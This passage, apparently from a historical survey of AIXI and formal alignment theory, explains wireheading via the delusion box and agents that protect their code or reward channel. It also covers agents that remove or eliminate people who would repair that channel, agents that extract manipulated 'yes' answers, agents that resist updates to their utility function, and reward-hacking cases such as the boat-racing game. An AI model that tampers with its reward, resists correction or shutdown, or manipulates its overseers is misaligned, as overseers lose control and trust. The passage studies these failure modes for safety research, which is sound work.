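These figures are upper bounds on the probability at which the agent would switch, because the calculation assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward in any world without a box. If honest work earns $r$ in both kinds of world, the threshold is $r$, or 0.5 and 0.9 in the two examples. The calculation also treats the choice as final, but an agent with a long horizon can try the box once and return to work if it fails. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left, earns 0.9 per step, and can find out whether the box works by giving up one step's reward. Trying the box earns a total of 1,000 if it exists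 and 899.1 if it does not, while never trying earns 900. The agent should therefore try the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is more than about 0.9%.

So higher rewards for honest work delay the agent's switch to the box but do not prevent it, unless honest work already earns the maximum reward. Ring and Orseau note that building the agent as one of Schmidhuber's Gödel machines would not help either, because using the box increases expected utility.

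The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to suspect that a box exists. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain from it, so a particular AIXI might never discover the box. Later work often states the conclusion without this condition. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), for example, cites the result as the reason that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks".

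The model is also relevant to Hutter's comparison with drug use. The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave its camera images unchanged, so it can still see the world and reason about it.

### Goals about observations

An agent given a goal instead of a reward has the same problem. Its utility function receives only the observations that come out of the box, so it gives the same value to a real success and a convincing picture of one.

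Let $n$ be the smallest number of observations that would satisfy the goal, and $l$ the number of steps that honest work would take. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so faking it is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-n}$ and honest work at most $2^{-l}$. The agent uses the box no later than when

$$P > 2^{\,n-l}$$

Suppose the goal is to see a finished bridge through the camera. One false image is enough, while building the bridge takes 20 steps. The threshold is then $2^{-19}$, or about one in 500,000. In this derivation the agent cheats because cheating is quicker. A designer could reduce the advantage by demanding a longer record, such as images of every stage of the work. If the record had to be as long as the work, the threshold would rise to 1. But the agent might still prefer the box, because the box can produce any record the designer specifies, while honest work can fail.

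A friendliness objective that scored streams of camera images would have the same weakness. An agent maximising it could show itself images of thriving people, regardless of what was happening to real people.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because a world it controls is easier to predict. Each error by a universal predictor discards at least half of the remaining prior weight. If the environments with a box together hold one eighth of the prior weight, about three errors are enough to establish that there is a box. Identifying the exact environment could take about a thousand errors if its weight is $2^{-1000}$. Once the agent thinks a box is more likely than not, it programs the box to produce a simple sequence and predicts it perfectly.

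Unlike the reward-seeker, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau thought these two were closer to human drug users.

### The agent that prefers the truth

The knowledge-seeking agent gains when its observations rule out hypotheses, so it gains little from observations it writes itself. Suppose again that the environments with a box hold one eighth of the prior weight. All of them would return whatever observations the agent invents, so inventing observations can never reduce the weight of the surviving hypotheses below one eighth. The agent can eliminate almost all of these hypotheses by looking at the inner environment instead. Ring and Orseau concluded that the informed version of this agent will not consistently use the box, which does not rule out occasional use.

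"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" calls the knowledge-seeking agent the only one of the four that behaves as designed, and suggests that it might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But its design doesn't refer to people. The agent would value a disease and its cure equally if they were equally informative, and harm to a person would give it no reason to stop an instructive experiment. It might also want resources and freedom of action to run more experiments. Its resistance to the delusion box shows that a utility function can give a universal agent a reason to look at the real world, but a friendly agent must also care what happens to the people in it.

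Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo who works on AIXI, discussed alternatives to reward as AIXI's goal in a LessWrong post, *responses to all criticisms of aixi*. Before he published his own work on the subject, the only serious published alternative he knew of was Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. He added that choosing a utility function that matches human values is roughly the same task as solving the alignment problem, which is getting an AI to pursue what people want. In Wyeth's view, AIXI does not solve this problem but separates it to some extent from the rest of the design.

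### When the world can rewrite the agent

Up to this point the agents could delude themselves without risk, because nothing could harm them. In a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) had let agents modify their own code. An agent could then change itself so much that it could no longer pursue its utility function, which gave the theory a concept of death.

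The second half of the delusion-box paper lets the environment rewrite the agent. The agent's program is a text stored in the inner environment, and an imaginary, infinitely fast computer runs it. At each step the agent proposes the next version of its code, and the environment returns the version that will actually run. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. The modifiable agent's formula instead uses the action that the returned program would take, so the agent can predict that it will act foolishly if it expects a foolish program to replace it.

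Ring and Orseau then defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step in which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argued that the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves in exactly the same way, under the following conditions:

- The environment can either leave the reward-seeker's code alone or replace it with one particular "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of zero.
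- The agent still receives all the information from the inner environment, including the true reward, alongside the false reward from the box.
- Both agents already know their environment.

The reward-seeking agent gives itself a reward of 1 while its code is intact and receives 0 once the simpleton replaces that code. The survival agent's utility function assigns the same values, and the two agents have the same horizon, so they make the same choices.

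Ring and Orseau presented their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems, though they gave proofs where they could. They thought this special case had a wider meaning and that learning agents would come to behave similarly. However, the result depends largely on the replacement program being a simpleton. The agent protects its code only because it needs that code to keep the reward signal high, so it would have no reason to resist a replacement that also set the reward to 1.

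Wanting to survive also does not make an agent well informed. In one of their examples, a certain action deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. After enough experience, the survival agent never takes that action again, so it would never discover if the action later became harmless.

The other agents face harder choices. The goal-seeking agent must blind itself to use the box, but it may need to see the world to stay safe. It might first find a safe state and then use the box, or do the real work if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because every look at the world risks a wrong prediction. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning. But intact code does not guarantee new knowledge, so it does not become a pure survival agent, though the threat of death makes it more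 cautious.

### From a captured signal to danger

An agent that has set its reward to the maximum might be harmless. It can't get a higher reward by taking over a factory or deceiving its owners, and it might leave the box running. Whether it does depends on how far ahead it plans and what might interrupt the reward signal.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at each step, but each step carries a 1% chance that someone will repair the reward channel, after which the agent will receive nothing. The agent can remove this risk permanently by giving up one step's reward. If it plans five steps ahead, it expects a total of about 4.85 from doing nothing and 4 from removing the risk, so it does nothing. If it plans 1,000 steps ahead, it expects about 99 from doing nothing and 999 from removing the risk, so it removes the risk.

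A short horizon gives people only limited protection. If someone reaches for the switch and the chance of repair rises to 50% per step, even the five-step agent expects a total reward of only about 0.97 if it does nothing, so it would gain by giving up one step's reward to remove the threat. The steeply discounting version of AIXI that Yudkowsky remembered Hutter proposing would therefore be safest if nobody tried to take its button away.

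Ring and Orseau's model has no people in it, so it does not show that the agent would harm anyone. They mentioned three ways the goal-seeking agent could reach a safe state: hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment. An optimal agent would choose whichever had the highest expected utility. An agent weaker than its overseers might hide or avoid tampering. Harm becomes likely if people would try to restore the signal, if the agent can stop them, and if stopping them has higher expected utility than hiding or bargaining. A more capable agent would meet the last two conditions more often, and its utility function would give no weight to people's welfare. Some risk of interruption would always remain, so the agent could also keep finding uses for more resources. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this argument in 2022.

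### An agent outside its own world

The survival result concerns an agent whose decision rule allows for changes to its code, which AIXI's rule does not. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because the theory puts a barrier between them and their environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating the player.

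Critics often illustrate the problem with a robot running AIXI that might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because it considers no hypothesis in which this would end its ability to choose. If the critics are right, AIXI would still fake its reward but might neglect the machine it runs on, which might make it both easier to switch off and more reckless than Ring and Orseau's modifiable agent.

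In an imaginary dialogue on the LessWrong Wiki, a critic and a defender of AIXI discuss several remedies. The defender suggests punishing the robot whenever it approaches something dangerous. The critic answers that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. It would also learn that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and might test the edge of a cliff when nobody was there. The defender then suggests adding programs that halt, to represent death. The critic replies that a program that reproduces the past and then halts is longer than one that reproduces it and carries on, so the universal prior would give the second a higher probability.

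In *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Wyeth objects that the usual set of programs already includes some that never halt but eventually stop producing percepts. These can represent death, and AIXI may sometimes consider them likely. Wyeth also points out that people survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies, perhaps because evolution had given them pain. If someone tampered with AIXI's machinery and its limbs did not move as it chose, it could learn that the world can interfere with its actions. Wyeth thinks this might allow approximations to a slightly extended AIXI to cope with having a body.

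Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had raised almost the opposite worry. He argued that AIXI would learn physics, conclude that a computer was already determining its actions, and behave erratically because it no longer expected its choices to matter. Wyeth replies that AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as a free input, so they don't have to explain where those actions come from. He adds that possibilities in which AIXI's choices make no difference should cancel out when it compares its options. Wyeth originally presented the post as a rebuttal of nearly all criticisms of AIXI, but later called that "a drastic overstatement" and accepted that many of the criticisms were roughly right, though not formal enough.

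For safety, the reward AIXI expects after the anvil falls matters more than whether it understands death. An environment where the reward is zero forever after the anvil falls is an ordinary computable one, and AIXI would avoid the anvil if it gave that environment enough weight. Even the critic in the dialogue accepts that AIXI can represent this outcome, but doubts that ordinary experience would make it seem probable. Whether AIXI protects itself therefore depends on its prior and training, and the arguments don't support a general claim that it must destroy itself or that it must protect itself.

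### Universal agents that predict themselves

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to let it predict its own actions by the same method it uses for percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole history as one sequence. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never settles on the correct rule, even in a trivial environment where each percept copies the last action. They also proved that the method learns any deterministic environment in its class after a standard adjustment that makes the predicted probabilities add up to 1. The failure needs a specially chosen sequence of actions that joint AIXI might never produce, so it remains unknown whether the agent would behave well in practice.

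Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which earlier researchers built on a "reflective oracle". This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the device. It lets an agent consider worlds that contain the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter are less convinced by Orseau and Ring's 2012 proposal, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. That model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

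*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) developed self-prediction into a full theory. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent starts with a prior that favours simple universes and updates it as the history grows. When it considers an action, it treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward given that evidence.

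The hard part was making sure the hypotheses include the truth. A universe that contains the agent also contains the agent's predictions about that universe, and adding hypotheses to cover the agent changes the agent. Meulemans and colleagues proved that there is a predictor that stays consistent even when the universes it predicts contain agents using the same predictor. Such agents can correctly predict one another without an endless chain of "I predict that you predict".

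This gives a different answer to Yudkowsky's challenge, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. An agent that recognises its copy takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so both can receive a payoff of 3 instead of 1. The prior favours this reasoning because a program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones.

An ordinary universal agent may avoid an action forever because it wrongly expects a disaster. Self-prediction adds another danger, since an embedded agent may also believe that merely departing from its usual policy is strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response. Random exploration can correct such beliefs, but it can also disable the agent.

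The theory does not allow for the agent or its environment rewriting the agent's policy, so it does not cover the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper. It also leaves the agent with a motive to use a delusion box, because the agent still maximises rewards that reach it as part of its percepts, and setting those rewards to the maximum is among the best outcomes it can hope for. A version of the agent that could also foresee damage to its own code would have more reason than AIXI to protect the machine it runs on, and would probably be closer to Ring and Orseau's survival agent.

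## Goals about the world instead of the signal, 2011 to 2018

A friendliness objective concerns people, whom the agent observes only indirectly through its percepts. In a forum discussion in 2012, Yudkowsky wrote that researchers could get AIXI to optimise any aspect of its sense data, but not a quality of the external universe. He wanted someone to solve a very small version of the problem, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The task was to specify an agent that would live in such a world and produce "gliders", five-cell patterns that travel across the grid, and not just the appearance of gliders. The agent could have unlimited computing power, but its designers could not tell it in advance what the world is made of. Yudkowsky called this an unsolved problem. Another participant suspected that it had no solution, because an agent that takes every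 possible model of the world seriously may be unable to care about anything in the real one.

### Utility over whole histories

In the same year a LessWrong contributor named Anja replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over the entire history of actions and observations, as Wyeth and Hutter also did in their 2025 generalisation of AIXI. This agent rates the history itself, so nobody has to send it a reward. But it may still be rating how the world looks to it rather than how the world is. Suppose a history gets 1 if the camera shows a garden at the end and 0 otherwise. The agent can plant a garden, which works with probability 0.7, or hang a photograph of a garden in front of the camera, which always works. Planting has an expected utility of 0.7 and the photograph has 1, so the agent hangs the photograph, for the same reason that a goal-seeking agent uses a delusion box.

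The history also includes the agent's actions, so the designers could give 0 to every history in which the agent hangs a photograph. In the post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen accepted that this helps a little, but pointed out that the agent would exploit any flaw in the prohibition. It might paint a garden on a wall, or pay someone else to hang the photograph. The designers would have to foresee every such trick.

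Mennen proposed to rate the world directly. In AIXI's theory, the program that runs the world and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. A utility function can therefore take the program $q$ as its input instead of the percepts. To make room for it, Mennen moved the rating inside the sum over programs:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1..o_m} u(q,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

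$u(q,a_1..a_m)$ is the utility of everything that happens when program $q$ runs with actions $a_1..a_m$. If the agent hangs up a photograph, the program contains a photograph but no garden, so the utility is 0. Planting scores 0.7, so the agent prefers it. Mennen concluded that such an agent would not wirehead.

The old formula can already express every goal that the new one can. Any rating of programs can be turned into a utility function over histories that leads to the same actions. The utility of each history is the average rating of the programs that would have produced it, weighted by their priors. If the rating favors programs that contain a garden, this function gives a low number to a history in which the agent hangs something in front of its camera and then sees a garden, because few of the programs that fit that history contain one. But to write such a function, someone must work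 out what probably lies behind every possible history. Mennen's formula leaves that inference to the agent, which is better at it than its designers.

The designers still have to write $u$, which must examine an arbitrary program and find the garden in it, although nothing in the program is labelled. Two programs can also produce exactly the same percepts while computing different worlds. One might compute a whole planet and another only the parts that the agent will ever see. If the second is three bits longer, it will always have one eighth of the first one's weight, because no observation can distinguish them. The agent's estimate of how many people its actions affect would depend partly on that ratio. One LessWrong commenter raised the further problem that a real world containing the agent may be too complex for any program the agent considers to match exactly. The programs that remain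 will then be approximations that predict the percepts well but may not describe people's lives equally well.

### Averaging over candidate goals

The philosopher Daniel Dewey had suggested in 2011 that designers need not settle on one utility function. The agent he proposed, the value learner, has a pool of candidate utility functions and rates a complete history $h$ by their weighted average:

$$\text{value}(h)=\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

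$P(u \mid h)$ is the probability that $u$ is the right function, given everything in the history. The agent chooses actions as AIXI does. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.7 probability that people want a garden and a 0.3 probability that they want a desert, and it can make either. Its expected utility is 0.7 if it makes a garden at once, but 1 if it first asks someone who will answer truthfully. An agent with a fixed utility function would have no such reason to ask.

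The result depends on the rule for $P(u \mid h)$, which the formula does not supply. Two agents could make the same predictions about every future percept and still disagree about whether a person who says "yes" wants a garden or is tired of being asked. The designers therefore have to decide what counts as evidence of a goal. If they leave the right utility function out of the pool of candidates, the agent cannot learn it from any amount of evidence.

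A careless rule also rewards the agent for manipulating the evidence. The formula weights each candidate goal by the evidence in the finished history, which the agent's actions help create. If the rule treats every "yes" as proof, the agent gains by extracting a "yes" to whichever goal is easiest to achieve. A better rule would account for how each answer was obtained and give no weight to answers obtained by threats.

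### Finding the goal in a learned model

Hibbard had once proposed rewarding an AI for human happiness. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, took a different approach, with two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its history. It then calculates utility from the internal states of that model. Because it can't be sure of those states, it averages over them:

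$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here $q$ is the learned model and $z$ is one possible history of its internal states. Hibbard compared this with caring about his dogs. While writing, he could not see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by that belief.

One of Hibbard's two worked examples amounts to a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random position. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guess the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves them alone. Hibbard did not give a general proof, and he noted that the incentive to keep watching depends on the world being partly random.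 In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the model would gain nothing from further observations.

A designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the goal must describe what to look for in the model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent would search its model for something that fits a description of John Smith, and then for his health. The description might include text, photographs and recordings. The search may find no match, or several. Hibbard accepted that the method cannot work in an environment the designers know nothing about, but he expected them to know enough about the physical world. Yudkowsky's objection about smiles and smileys still applies. A good replica might fit the same photographs and recordings, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the man to the replica unless the description ruled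 the replica out.

Even a correct match may not last, because the agent may replace its model with a better one. Peter de Blanc, of the Singularity Institute, called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is the collection of states and objects that a model contains, and in a crisis the goal refers to something that the new model lacks. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. AIXI avoids the crisis because its percepts stay the same whatever it believes about physics, but de Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, not the reward signal.

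His remedy was to translate the goal with a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one. A second map goes the other way. The agent adjusts both maps until, when translated through them, the two models' predictions of the effects of actions and the resulting observations match as closely as possible. In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five. The best result of ten runs matched the two ends correctly, so the agent still wanted to stand there.

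The same map gives a less clear answer if the agent's goal was to stand in the second cell from the left. It matches the new middle cell to the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each, so the agent would now give full value to the new second cell and about half value to the new middle one. The map uses only the structure of the two models, so it can't take into account why anyone wanted the agent in the second cell. A goal about people would have the same problem whenever a new model divided the world differently and left it unclear what counts as a person. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc, suitable only for a certain class of models, and too slow for large ones.

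### Leaving the goal to a deliberation

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* proposes another option, an agent built in two stages that uses people's judgments of each outcome. The first stage takes no actions and only learns a model of the world, including each person in it, while separate systems of human-level ability talk to people on its behalf. The second stage acts, and rates each possible future by asking the modelled people to score it from 0 to 1. A person can judge many particular cases this way without having to write down general values, which psychologists have found people do badly.

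Hibbard noticed that such an agent could raise its score by changing what people value, so he had it use the values people held when the second stage began. He also fixed the list of people at that moment, so the agent would gain nothing by creating new people who were easily pleased. He argued that the agent would never cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction almost the lowest possible rating.

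That conclusion holds only as far as the modelled answers are accurate. Hibbard admitted that the modelled people would be picturing a future rather than living in it. They would also see it only briefly. An agent that searches for the highest ratings would favour futures that look best when seen briefly, which may not be the best to live in.

Paul Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. The full version of this definition starts with detailed records of a person's behaviour and a mathematical model that reproduces them. The utility function is whatever this modelled person would arrive at after a very long deliberation in a simulated setting, with enormous computing power to help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity, since the designers specify a process for finding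 the goal instead of the goal itself.

The result of the deliberation is a mathematical fact, like a distant digit of pi, so the agent cannot change it by seizing a channel. The designers also don't have to define a garden or a person, because the deliberators can do that. But no real computer could run the deliberation, so a bounded agent would have to act on an estimate of the result. The model of the person would also have to stay accurate in a situation unlike any in the records. One critic asked whether the agent could still influence the result if the deliberators tried to predict it, by behaving in whatever way would lead them to choose an easy goal. One reply was that the agent has no such influence if the deliberators ignore it.

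*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposed what Christiano thought was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider the proposal an adequate way to control an AI.

### Reward as evidence

Rewards are much easier to provide than any of these goals. Everitt and Hutter (2016) therefore kept rewards in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, but their agent treats a reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function. They used a game of chess to show that this alone does not prevent wireheading.

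Suppose the agent considers two utility functions. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the first, which is the true one and gives a lost game −1. It assigns 1/3 to the second, which gives a lost game +1. Both give a neutral position 0. The agent can deliberately lose and also fix its reward signal at +1. A reward of +1 after a loss fits only the second function, so the agent would then be certain that losing was the goal and that it had achieved it. It calculates that this plan is worth 1 and that keeping the game neutral is worth 0, so it loses on purpose.

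Everitt and Hutter stopped this by restricting the agent's actions. The agent can predict its reward from its knowledge of the world, including the state of its sensors, or from its beliefs about the true utility function alone. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that could follow. After a loss with a rigged signal, the first prediction gives a reward of +1 with certainty, while the second gives that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. The rule still allows the agent to lose without touching the signal, but this has an expected utility of $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(1)=-\tfrac{1}{3}$, which is worse than a neutral position.

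They proved that under this rule the agent values an action only for its effect on the world, judged by its present beliefs about the true utility function. The agent can still learn, much as deciding to open the fridge should not change how likely you think it is to contain milk, but seeing the milk should. In a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state where the signal stuck at its maximum. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent only states with an intact signal.

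The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designers must also ensure that the two predictions agree whenever the signal is intact. Everitt and Hutter only sketched a way to do this, using a few states that the designers know to be safe. The rule can also miss some tampering. In the neutral chess position both utility functions imply a reward of 0, so a signal stuck at 0 would pass. The agent has no reason to break its signal in this way, and Everitt and Hutter assumed that it would not do so by accident. They left open whether the method could handle a change of ontology.

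### When an agent protects its utility function

A good utility function is of little use if the agent later replaces it. The usual argument against this happening is that an agent judges every change by its current function. Suppose an agent's utility function gives 1 to gardens and 0 to all other places, and the agent can rewrite it to give 1 to every place. Without the change, it reaches a garden with probability 0.8. With the change, it would stop trying and would reach one with probability 0.5. The change would lower expected utility under the current function from 0.8 to 0.5, so the agent refuses.

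This depends on how the agent evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of agent. A realistic agent reasons as in the garden example. A hedonistic agent rates the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it expects 1 from the change and makes it. An ignorant agent uses its present function but overlooks how the change would affect its later behaviour. It expects 0.8 either way, so it is indifferent to the change and might rewrite its goal. Agents whose theory separates them from the world, as AIXI's does, are usually ignorant in this sense.

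Hibbard proved in 2012 that a self-modifying agent will keep its utility function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, its environment has no access to its program, and it changes itself only for a strict gain. Like the Gödel machine, such an agent would preserve even a mistaken utility function.

An exception can arise when other agents would reward a change of goal. Suppose a neighbour will double the number of gardens if the agent comes to care a little about the neighbour's deserts too. The agent may then gain, by its present standards, from changing its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) adds that others must be able to observe the change at least partly, or they would have no reason to treat the agent differently. An agent might also have a utility function that directly rewards changing it.

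People may not want an agent's goal to stay fixed. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard argued that human values will change and that it would be catastrophic for AI systems to run the world to serve our old ones. He wanted the agent to be defined so that its utility function is regularly updated, whether or not the current function favours the updates. His preservation proof does not cover such an agent, because the agent doesn't choose the updates. But if the agent plans ahead with its current function, it has a reason to prevent the next update. Everitt and Hutter raised the same difficulty about an agent that adopts a new utility function at each step as it learns. Such an agent would try to avoid learning, and might even remove its ability to learn, so that its later selves would share its present goal.

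### Rewards that may be wrong anywhere

Everitt and Hutter assumed that the reward signal stays intact unless the agent tampers with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. In its model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The model covers both wireheading and ordinary errors. In one real case, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets, which earned it a high score while it lost every race. In a hypothetical case, a household robot finds that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading.

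"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows which world it is in. The paper shows that if every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent receives the same information in both worlds, so it acts the same way. If it collects a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world, it collects 10 in the other. The robot can suspect that the shower's high reward is false, but it can't rule out that the shower's reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is false.

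Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the theorem allows observed and true rewards to be entirely unrelated. It does not show that rewards are useless in practice, where designers know something about when their signals fail. A second result is more troubling because it allows for such knowledge. Even if only a few states are corrupt, the agent can never get trapped, and high true rewards are common, there are worlds in which a learning agent does almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. For almost any prior, this applies even to an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true reward. If it can't find out which states are corrupt, it may settle permanently in one of them.

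Better sources of information can solve this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so the robot learns about the shower from a sensor that the shower has broken. If it could also get a report about the shower while in the kitchen, it could compare the two. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn all the true rewards if, for each state, it gets a report from a place it knows to be safe, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. If at most one place is corrupt, three reports are enough, because at least two will be correct and agree. The agent's average regret then falls towards zero.

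They applied this test to several methods. An agent that watches a person act learns mainly about states near its current one, so it may not get enough independent reports. Stories can describe any situation and are available almost anywhere. A supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is in a laboratory that its designers have made safe. They concluded that stories and evaluations could overcome faulty sensors under fairly realistic assumptions. For an agent without such sources, they suggested choosing at random among states with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. Under their simplifying assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, this agent's regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

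The voting argument assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives a report. If a supervisor makes the same mistake everywhere, or most stories share a prejudice, more reports will only confirm the error.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI infers a person's goals from their behavior. Most such methods assume that people act optimally apart from random errors, which causes trouble because people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an AI could infer without this assumption, even if it knew exactly what the person would do in every situation.

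They described a person as a pair: a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. A person who always walks towards gardens may love gardens and plan well, hate gardens and always choose the worst option, or not care and walk that way from habit. More observation would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict everything the person does. Asking the person would not help either, unless the AI assumes something about how answers relate to wishes, because an answer is one more action.

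Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a universal agent's preference for simple explanations, which lets it continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, does not help it choose between these two descriptions. To turn the garden-lover into the garden-hater, a program only has to reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The two descriptions therefore have almost the same length, and the universal prior gives them similar weight. An AI that acted on the wrong one would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

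Some of the simplest accounts of a person's behaviour are ones that nobody would accept. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what he or she does at each moment, so no action is a mistake. Both add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. A sensible account must add information about which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this bias for each kind of goods and each person.

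Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that sensible accounts are more complex. They cited evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Their results also depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Someone could invent a language in which the right account is the shortest, but they would need to know the right account first.

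Yet people infer one another's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that to do this, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. They called these "normative assumptions" because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. They were hopeful that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what people want. They considered one attempt promising, in which a program first assumes that people are nearly rational and then adjusts its model of their planning to fit what they do. They objected to narrowing the range of possible planners by treating many biases as efficient uses of limited thinking time, because this would be very difficult in practice and would assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

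It is easy to accept that people usually get what they want when the choice is simple, and if designers assume this, the AI can rule out the garden-hater. It could still conclude that people want exactly what they do, for example, that a smoker who is trying to quit wants every relapse. To rule that out, the designers must decide which human choices are mistakes.

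## How the prior and the scale of utility change an optimal agent, 2015 and 2016

Even if the designers wrote a friendliness objective that everyone accepted, a universal agent would still need a prior. In Hutter's theory, the designer can choose the universal computer, and the lengths of programs for that computer set the prior's starting weights.

The choice of universal computer makes little difference to prediction. A program of fixed length can translate one computer's language into another's, so changing the computer adds at most a constant to the limit on wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can correct its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a false belief about an action it never takes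 can last forever.

### A prior that enforces a dogma

Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI keep to a policy chosen in advance. Suppose that AIXI's reward faithfully measures people's health from 0 to 1, and that the chosen policy is never to release a new medicine. Now imagine an environment that behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect, except that if the agent ever releases a medicine, everyone's health falls to 0 and stays there. The dogmatic prior gives this punishing environment most of the weight:

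$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\nu$ is the punishing environment, $\xi$ is the average of all computable environments under the original prior, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the new prior is as universal as the old one.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.91 to the punishing environment and 0.09 to its ordinary expectations. Suppose it ordinarily expects an average health of 0.3 without the medicine and 0.9 with it. Withholding the medicine is worth 0.3, because the average health is then the same under both parts of the prior. Releasing it is worth 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.9, or about 0.08, so the optimal action is to withhold it.

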